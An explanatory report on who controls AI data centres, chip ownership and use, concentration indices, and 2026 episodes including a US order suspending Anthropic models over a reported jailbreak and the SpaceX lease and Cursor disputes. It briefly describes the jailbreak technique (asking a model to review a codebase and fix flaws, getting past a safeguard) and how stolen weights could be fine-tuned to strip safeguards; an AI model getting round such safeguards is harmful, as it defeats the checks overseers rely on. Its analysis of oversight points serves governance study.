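# Control of AI data centres and the economics of running model copies

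## How a model runs in a data centre and who can stop it

The most capable AI models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and the company that trained a model often owns neither the chips nor the building. A single chatbot answer can depend on a government, an electricity supplier, a landlord, a chip owner, a cloud company, the company that trained the model and a business that built a product on it. Nearly all of them can interrupt the service, but far fewer can change what the model does. Training costs a great deal before the model has any customers, and the need to recover that money affects how many copies operators run and what they charge.

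### One request, from the keyboard to the chips and back

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's online assistant to move a flight to Thursday. The assistant uses a language model that another company built and the airline pays to access. The airline's software puts the traveller's request into a longer message that begins with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the traveller never sees (for example, "discuss bookings only"). The software also includes earlier turns of the conversation because the model has no memory between calls, as DZone's *LLM Request Response Cycle* points out. The message then reaches a gateway, where software checks the airline's access key and usage limit and picks a model version and a group of machines.

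*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names for the machines that run a model. A node is a single computer, which may hold several AI chips. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work on a task together. A data centre is the facility that houses clusters and supplies what they need to run.

The model's weights are already in the memory of some of these chips. Weights are the numbers set during training, and the file that contains them is in practice the trained model, so anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it. Running a model on new input to get output is called inference. A serving instance is one loaded set of weights, together with the software and chips that run it. A large service has many instances, which receive requests through one shared entry point. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes a layout in which admission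 control decides whether to accept a request, and a router then chooses an instance for it. According to *Simple is Better* (2026), the router may discard some candidates, then scores the rest and sends the request to the one with the best score. An instance that still has the earlier part of the same conversation in memory can be a good choice because it has less to reprocess.

Software first cuts the message into tokens (short fragments, often a word or part of one). The chosen instance then handles the request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole message at once and stores intermediate results in a working memory called the key-value cache. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache at every step. The output tokens travel back through the gateway to the airline's software and then to the traveller's screen.

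The traveller shares the instance with other users. At each step the engine makes one pass through the model for a whole batch of requests and produces one token for each request in the decode phase. New requests join the batch as finished ones leave. Batching saves many memory reads, because the chips can read the weights once and use them for every request in the batch. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes this as spreading the work of loading the model.

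From here on, a "model copy" means one running instance of a model doing one stream of work, such as the traveller's conversation. Many copies can share one loaded set of weights. Some writers use "copy" for the loaded set itself, which makes each copy sound far more expensive.

### Why the file is cheap to copy and expensive to run

Copying a model's weights takes some storage and network time and leaves the original intact. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) groups trained models with data and algorithms as intangible goods that people can share at almost no cost and that are hard to recall once released. A chip, by contrast, has finite throughput, and while one party uses it, another cannot.

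Sastry and colleagues guessed in early 2024 that a single running copy of a model, meaning one set of weights loaded onto chips, needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and that a model in high demand needs thousands. Each conversation also takes up space in the key-value cache. When the cache fills up, the engine pauses some requests and frees their space, and it must recompute or reload the dropped data before they can continue. Hardware therefore limits how many copies can run at once, however many copies of the file exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses this limit in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, where one method of estimation starts from the chip capacity the company has for inference.

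Control over a running model depends on both the weights and the chips, which different organisations often hold. A thief who steals the weights still needs chips to run the model, and a government that seizes a data centre full of chips cannot run it if the weights are not there.

### The chain of control

The state comes first because it can give orders to everyone below it. It has power over sites in its territory and over companies of its nationality. American law, for instance, lets the authorities compel an American cloud company to hand over data that it keeps abroad. A state can close a building, forbid a sale or bar a developer from serving certain users. But it seldom has its own staff at the machines, so it works through the companies' engineers, and it has no direct control over weights that a foreign company keeps abroad. Governments that worry about another state using such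 powers against them buy "sovereign" services, which run on local hardware. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI increase domestic control over machines, data and local deployment, but often leave the buyer dependent on foreign suppliers in a different way.

The power supplier and the owner of the site can also stop a model. Sastry and colleagues note that whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it from the network or the electricity. A utility doesn't possess the chips but can cut the site's supply, though generators on the site may keep the machines running for a time. A landlord can end a lease where the contract allows, or decline to renew it. Neither can easily target one model. Cutting the power stops the airline's assistant and everything else running in the same hall, and someone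 who knows only that a building is a data centre does not know which models run inside. For them to find out, the data centre's owner would have to monitor the machines and report on their use, as Sastry and colleagues note.

The compute owner is the company that owns the chips, whether it uses them or rents them out. It can withdraw them from a renter during a dispute, or keep them for its own work once a contract ends. The owner and the user are often different firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI. A site developer or outside investors may own part of a cluster jointly with a technology company, and a lender may hold it as collateral. Chips can also be rented more than once, as when Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers. An owner whose chips are re-rented may not know whose model they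 are running, and without the weights it cannot run that model for anyone else.

The cloud provider rents out access to chips, which it usually owns. It can stop a customer mainly by suspending or closing the customer's account. Under the standard customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, the company may suspend a customer, or any of that customer's own users, immediately upon notice for reasons that include a security risk, possible liability for AWS, a material breach of the agreement and unpaid bills. AWS may also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, or at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". On paper, a government request is therefore enough for AWS to cut a customer off, although AWS may disclose the customer's content to a government only where the law or a binding order requires it. Customers normally have 30 days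 after termination to retrieve their files, but AWS doesn't promise this when it terminates for cause or at a government's request, which would be a serious matter for a developer that kept its only weights there. The developers that rent the most presumably negotiate their own contracts, so these terms are better evidence about ordinary customers than about the biggest ones.

Cloud providers can cut off a customer more easily than they can cut off a particular model. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that revoking an account is highly feasible and already widely done, but that a provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to cut off one model. Billing records and basic hardware data probably let a provider distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate the amount of compute, but they do not identify the model. This assessment covers rented machines.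 It leaves out services in which the cloud company itself hosts a ready-made model and therefore knows which model each request is for. Bedrock, the AWS service of this kind, already refuses requests for a model when a customer's settings do not meet that model's conditions.

Who can read the traffic depends on the route it takes. The airline's requests pass through the developer's systems if they go to the developer's own gateway, but not if they go through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, and the developer sees no prompts, answers or logs there. Some developers still want somebody to watch for misuse, and make human review a condition of access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, this applies to certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30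 days and may review them, but shares nothing with the developer. A customer that refuses cannot use those models unless it obtains an exemption.

The developer trained the model and holds the weights. It can withdraw the model, retrain it, replace it with a new version, cap its use and turn customers away. It is usually also the operator, the party that decides how many copies run and for whom. But it cannot run the model without chips. If a cloud company hosts the model in accounts the developer cannot access, the developer seems to need the company's cooperation to withdraw it there. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

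The last party is the customer, here the airline. It writes its own instructions to the model, decides who may use the assistant and can move to another supplier. Under the AWS agreement, it must immediately suspend any user who it learns has caused a breach of the terms. It can alter the weights only through whatever retraining service the developer sells, and it cannot keep the assistant running if someone above it cuts off the supply.

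### Stopping a model and changing it

Stopping the airline's assistant requires no understanding of the model. Breaking any one link in the chain may be enough, at least until the airline or the developer replaces that link. But this only stops the service in a particular place. The weights survive, and anyone with another copy of them and enough chips can run the model again. To end a model altogether, someone would have to reach everyone who has a copy.

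Changing what a model does is harder than stopping it, because it takes access to the weights or to the system prompt, the instructions the model is given. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights and so affects every copy that runs from the new version. Editing the system prompt is quicker and cheaper, but affects only the conversations that begin with that prompt. A landlord or a power company can do neither, and can only shut the model down. The developer can make the assistant steer travellers towards one hotel chain or avoid mentioning a certain minister, and so, within limits, can the airline.

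Some controls operate outside the model, such as input and output filters, usage limits and the router. They change what users receive without changing the weights. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer, the deployer who serves the model, the end user and anyone who fine-tunes it. In his analysis, fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, while controls on the platform can persist. A party that obtains the weights can therefore remove the developer's safeguards, but may still face the platform's if it has to rent someone else's machines. Ansari also lists as a threat a deployer that lies about which model it is serving. Such a deployer can change the behaviour users see without editing the weights, by serving a different model under the same name.

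A cloud company that holds a developer's weights on its own machines is much closer to being able to change the model than a landlord is. Contracts, access controls and encryption stand in the way, but it is unclear how much they would hold back a determined provider. A state can more directly order the developer to make the change, but it then relies on the developer's engineers to carry it out and needs some way to check that they did. Anyone can see when a service has stopped running, but Heim and colleagues thought a compute provider could not yet check the details of a workload without direct access to the customer's code and data.

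### Three cost terms

A fixed cost does not grow with the number of copies running. For an AI model, it is mainly the cost of research and training, which the developer pays in advance and which is the same whether ten people or ten million use the model.

Marginal cost is the cost of running one more copy for one more hour, mostly chip time and electricity. It is small while chips that have already loaded the model's weights can fit another copy in their batch, and jumps when the batch is full and the next copy needs more chips. Many companies charge by the token, which Sastry and colleagues interpret as an attempt to account for the compute that inference uses.

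Cost recovery means earning enough above marginal cost to pay for training and research. A developer that sold every hour of every copy at marginal cost would cover its running expenses but not its training costs, so it must charge some customers more or find the money elsewhere.

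## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies, known in the industry as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute (the capacity of chips to do calculations) that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% is still the latest figure because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, whose data were not yet final. Google owns the most, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and most of that is TPUs, the chips it designs.

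Ownership matters most for determining who could take chips away from a developer. It is weak evidence of who decides what the chips do day to day, because four of the five hyperscalers (all but Meta) rent out part of what they own.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker has sold, mainly from the maker's reported revenue and the average price of a chip. It then divides the chips among owners. It assigns chips designed by Google and Amazon to those companies, and all Huawei chips to China.

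Ownership of Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, is hard to estimate. The company has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. To divide that half among them, Epoch AI uses estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, who both had Microsoft as by far the biggest buyer in 2024. It then checks the result against what each company says it spent on buildings and equipment. This check led Epoch AI to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom, which Epoch AI found implausible.

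The 71% is an estimate based partly on other people's estimates. Epoch AI first put the share at about two-thirds in its newsletter. In April 2026 it corrected its world total, which had been about 5% too high because it had counted some of Oracle's chips a second time under "Other". That correction would account for most of the difference between the two figures.

The unit used to count chips is another source of error. Epoch AI converts every chip into Nvidia H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that each can theoretically do. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. But chips also differ in how much memory they have and how fast they can read it, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which is usually limited by calculation speed. Running a model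 depends more on memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A company with 25% of the H100e may therefore be able to run noticeably more or less than 25% of the world's model copies.

The totals also include chips that nobody has switched on yet. Makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. By the end of 2025, makers had sold about 20 million H100e. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if the usual delay was one quarter, and perhaps 12 million if it was two quarters.

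The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years, but it may not keep rising at that pace. They bought only a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 2025, and their share of the total reaches 71% largely because Google and Amazon make their own chips. Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic plans to buy a large number of TPUs, which would make it an owner of chips rather than only a renter.

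### Who is using them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX. The last column shows each developer's median estimate as a share of the sum of the five medians.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e, median) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
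|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among frontier models, cloud customers and other work, such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

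OpenAI's figure rests on the best evidence. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. As a check, Epoch also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

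The Anthropic estimate is less reliable because it starts from a rival's guess. In a leaked memo, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips, or a burst of growth late in the year, could explain the difference. The estimates for the two companies also count slightly different things. Epoch AI includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models on their own platforms, which Anthropic pays for. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, which OpenAI did not pay for, though including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

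Some of this compute goes to research and training rather than to serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (which includes training) and inference, which left roughly 870,000 H100e, half of its median, for serving all its users. In 2024 it gave a larger share to research, and most of that research compute went on experiments rather than on the final training runs that produced finished models. Most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went on research and training. A developer can move chips between research and serving customers without anybody's permission, so the number of copies that customers get depends partly on its internal budget decisions. It can't do this with the chips that a cloud company uses to host the developer's models.

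The five developers are the largest users Epoch AI has studied, but others probably use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that all five together probably used less than half. The September medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million, or about 51% of 12 million if chips take two quarters to come into use. Smaller developers, open-weight models (whose weights anyone may download), recommender systems and models for images, biology and robots probably account for most of the rest. Epoch AI has not tried to break this remainder down, and calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

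This matters for attempts to control a model by controlling its developer. If all five developers stopped serving customers, about half of the world's AI chips, and possibly more, would keep running other workloads. Someone who had stolen a model's weights could try to run the model on those chips.

### An index of concentration, and how to misread it

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index (also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index), which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

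For the five developers in the table the sum is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

The index of 2,200 is equivalent to about four and a half equal companies. It is above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, but this does not show that the use of AI compute is highly concentrated. Any five companies score at least 2,000, even if their shares are equal, so most of the 2,200 comes from looking at only five companies. Uncertainty in the medians has a much smaller effect. Moving the estimate for DeepMind to the top of its interval raises the index only to about 2,450.

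A market concentration index must measure each user's share of all compute. With 16 million H100e as the world total, OpenAI's share falls to 11% and SpaceXAI's to 4%, and the five together contribute only about 325 points. The true index is higher, but nobody can say by how much without knowing who uses the other 62%. Google and Meta use some of it to run recommender systems on a large scale, and an index that counted whole companies instead of their AI labs would add that compute to their shares.

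The same calculation for owners uses more complete data. Google has about 25% of the world's AI compute, Meta has about 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together have about 36%. The index would be lowest if those three were equal in size, and even then it would be about 1,150. Based on these rough figures, ownership is probably more concentrated than use.

Leading AI developers are using a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. It presents this as a naive illustration, not a forecast, and notes that the two could not keep quadrupling for long after that unless the whole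 industry did too. More recent spending suggests the trend is continuing. *Leading AI companies*, also from Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's new capacity comes from a whole data centre leased from SpaceXAI, an arrangement that changed who uses the compute but not who owns it.

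If chip use became more concentrated, two companies would make more of the decisions about how many model copies run and for whom, even if the number of chip owners stayed the same.

### The largest sites

Sites are the unit to count for physical control and physical failure, because a fire or a power cut happens at a particular place. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator. These buildings may not be networked together, so the failure of one need not stop the others.

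The largest AI data centre by power capacity in November 2026 is the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's figures cover computing hardware only, and an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Colossus 2 first by computing power, probably because the Amazon chips that filled New Carlisle in 2025 do less calculation per megawatt than Nvidia's newer ones.

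Epoch AI lists the owner and user of each site, and the two are rarely the same company at the top of the list. Amazon owns New Carlisle and Anthropic uses it, while Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. SpaceXAI uses Colossus 2 itself but shares it with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor.

No single site holds much of the world's compute. New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 3% of a world total of 16 million. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* was tracking 86 sites that together had an estimated 44% of the total, an average of about half a percent each.

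A single site can hold a much larger share of one developer's compute than of the world's. Those 470,000 H100e made up about 40% of Anthropic's estimated compute in December 2025. SpaceXAI's compute was even more concentrated, with about nine-tenths of it at the two Colossus sites in the same metropolitan area. OpenAI had spread its work more widely. If it had used all of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which the two companies share, the site would have provided about a fifth of its compute. These shares are rough because they combine estimates from different pages of Epoch AI's data, but the differences between the companies are too large for rounding to explain.

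The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. Microsoft plans 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin by 2028, more than twice New Carlisle's current capacity. Since the world's total computing power also tripled in 2025, the largest site's share has probably risen only slightly, if at all. A failure at one of these sites would disable much more computing power than it would have two years ago, but about the same fraction of the world's total.

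### Countries and governments

Measuring a state's power over AI compute requires data on both where the chips are, for its power over sites, and who owns them, for its power over companies. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 71% figure for the hyperscalers is nearly the same, but it measures ownership, and those companies also build abroad while other companies own chips in America. The American government can reach some compute because of where it is, some because of who owns it, and much of it for both reasons.

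China's share is harder to measure. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI data that count only legal sales and Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's compute. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American export rules generally allow. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the Chinese figures in data on individual clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and little information is available. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap with American companies, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share of ownership has fallen over time.

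Governments own little of the world's AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) collected data on 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025 and found that companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% to about 80%. Governments and universities, which once had the leading machines, were left with at most a fifth. The United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it probably over-represents public machines because governments tend to announce what they buy.

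Epoch AI's ownership data suggest a similar upper limit on public compute outside China. The hyperscalers and Chinese companies together account for about 76% of the total, and the remaining 24% or so also includes compute owned by SpaceXAI and rental companies such as CoreWeave.

The shift to company ownership is unlikely to reverse because of the cost of leading systems. If the trends in Pilz and colleagues' data continued, the leading system in 2030 would need about $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. Governments have few chips of their own to offer or withhold, so a government that wants influence over frontier models has to regulate, rent or requisition chips that companies own.

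### The suppliers behind the chips

Concentration is much higher among the companies that supply chip production. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates Herfindahl indices for each stage of production. Cloud platforms score 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150, both below the 1,800 mark. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, comes from three companies and scores 4,174. The advanced packaging that joins processors to this memory scores 8,100, because one company does close to 90% of it. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives that stage the maximum score of 10,000. Earlier in the supply chain, China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and that market scores close to 9,800.

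These numbers are easier to interpret than the 2,200 for developers, because each covers a whole stage of production that buyers cannot easily bypass. A high score does not prove that the company at that stage abuses its position. Akimitsu argues that the danger at these points is losing the supply, since the inputs are too small a part of a chip's cost for higher prices to matter much. Competition authorities can do little about this risk, because many of the companies and refineries are abroad or state-controlled. Governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

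A chip supplier that stops deliveries can limit a developer's growth, but it cannot switch off a model, because chips already in a data centre keep working. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year was less than a year old. At that rate of growth, a developer that had planned to train its next model or serve new customers on chips still on order would notice the loss within months.

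## Orders, contracts and refusals that cut off a model

A government can cut off a model much faster than a chip supplier can. On Friday 12 June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide within hours. Companies that have cut off a model or its chips, or reserved the right to, have usually given the other party weeks or months to prepare. In two commercial cases in 2026, the parties signed new terms before any cutoff took effect.

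### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and a more capable model, Mythos 5, to selected organisations. The US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from both models using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to other countries. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

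The order left Americans free to use the models. Anthropic cut them off too because the ban took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access to the newest models but could still use others, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

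The state gave an order to a domestic company, whose staff carried it out on machines that mostly belonged to other firms. Nobody had to touch a chip or a power line. Customers abroad had no say, even though their own governments had given no such order.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from press reports and Anthropic. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, relayed reports that Amazon had told the Trump administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to these reports, the jailbreak opened up Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House became worried that China could get access to the model. Amazon owns Anthropic's largest data centre and hosts its models for other customers, so it could have interrupted Anthropic's service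 itself in several ways. If the reports are right, Amazon did none of these things, but telling the government about the jailbreak set off a much wider interruption, whether or not Amazon wanted one.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this on the night of the order. It understood the complaint to be about Fable 5, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It argued that if every frontier developer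 had to recall models over narrow bypasses, nearly all new releases would stop. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the demonstration. It reported that at least eight could, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026). If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from them. But Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, and it tested only the technique it had seen, so the test doesn't show whether officials had a broader worry about who was using Mythos 5. Anthropic conceded that the technique got past a safeguard, but considered the task routine defensive work that the safeguard had blocked out of caution. The two sides therefore seem to have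 disagreed mainly about how serious a bypass has to be before a government may recall a model.

Access returned in stages after several weeks of talks between Anthropic and the administration. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic announced on 27 June that the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a set of organisations, and on 30 June that the controls had been lifted. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a filter that blocks the reported behaviour. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

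Claude Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own platforms. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company was still working to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's service, and Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations. A lag like this is likely if cloud companies run their own installations of a model and someone has to switch each one back on.

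Anthropic had to negotiate and change its safeguards to restore access to the model. Customers had no part in the talks and could only switch to another model or wait.

A similar order in future might have a narrower effect. The government's order led to a worldwide shutdown partly because the developer had no software to verify users' nationality. A developer that had it could keep serving Americans, but would still have to find a way to run the model without its foreign engineers.

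### SpaceX's lease to a rival

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would lease all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns the chips and competes with Anthropic by training its own model, Grok. Anthropic holds the weights of the models it runs there and decides who may use them.

SpaceX had technical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays connecting the site to its other data centres, and that the site had a mixture of chip types. Such a mixture is a bigger problem for training one large model than for serving many separate conversations. Anthropic wanted the site mainly for its paying customers, and said the new capacity would let it raise usage limits and stop throttling some subscribers at peak hours,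 according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Those subscribers would probably be the first to notice if SpaceX took the chips back.

Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX committed the two companies for much less than the three years described in news reports, which put its value at nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). According to SpaceX's first public filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a reduced fee in May and June, but either party could leave on 90 days' notice. A week later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, posted on X that the lease ran for 180 days, that each side had to give 90 days' notice before leaving, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

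The final June prospectus reconciles the two accounts. Either side could give 90 days' notice, but only after the first three months, which makes about 180 days in total. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this prospectus with the terms Anthropic filed in October before its own stock-market listing. By then the capacity also included parts of the newer Colossus 2.

| Terms as filed | Monthly fee at full capacity | Earliest notice | Earliest end |
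|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, by SpaceX | $1.25 billion | about August 2026 | early November 2026 |
| October 2026, by Anthropic | about $3.1 billion | January and March 2027 (two agreements) | early April and late May 2027 |

The lease did not end when Musk's 180 days ran out in November 2026, because the companies had already amended it. The amendment more than doubled the monthly fee and moved the first possible exit to the following spring. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The amended lease kept the 90-day clause, which also appears in SpaceX's agreement with Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection pays $150 million a month and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after three months. The clause looks like SpaceX's standard practice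 rather than a special hold over Anthropic.

Musk also made a remark about SpaceX reclaiming the compute. Anthropic's announcement did not mention a right to do so, and no one has confirmed that the contract includes one. Such a right would matter more now than in May, because the amended agreements have initial periods in which neither party can cancel. It could let SpaceX take the chips back over Anthropic's conduct during those periods, or in less than 90 days. Without it, SpaceX would have to wait or find a breach.

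In June, SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, that if the deal with Anthropic ended, the company could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. They were arguing that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts, which gave them a reason to make ending the deal sound easy. By the third quarter, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. Bloomberg later reported that this was Anthropic. SpaceX would need about 20 new customers paying at Reflection's rate to replace the fee it expects from Anthropic once all the capacity is running.

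Ending the lease would hurt Anthropic too. A developer can't build hundreds of megawatts of capacity in three months, and the shortage that would help SpaceX find new tenants would make it harder for Anthropic to find another landlord. An owner's threat to end such a lease is credible mostly when it has another use for the chips. SpaceX may have another use if Grok's training needs grow, though the problems that led it to rent out Colossus 1 make that site poorly suited to training.

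### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

OpenAI used a similar power against SpaceX that summer. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a tool for writing software that lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited period in which to cancel if Cursor changed ownership, and it used that clause on 28 August. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) set 12 November as the proposed end date, 76 days away and the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing OpenAI models but get no new ones.

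OpenAI's stated reason was that it distrusted the buyer. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had to be especially careful about how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure. He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

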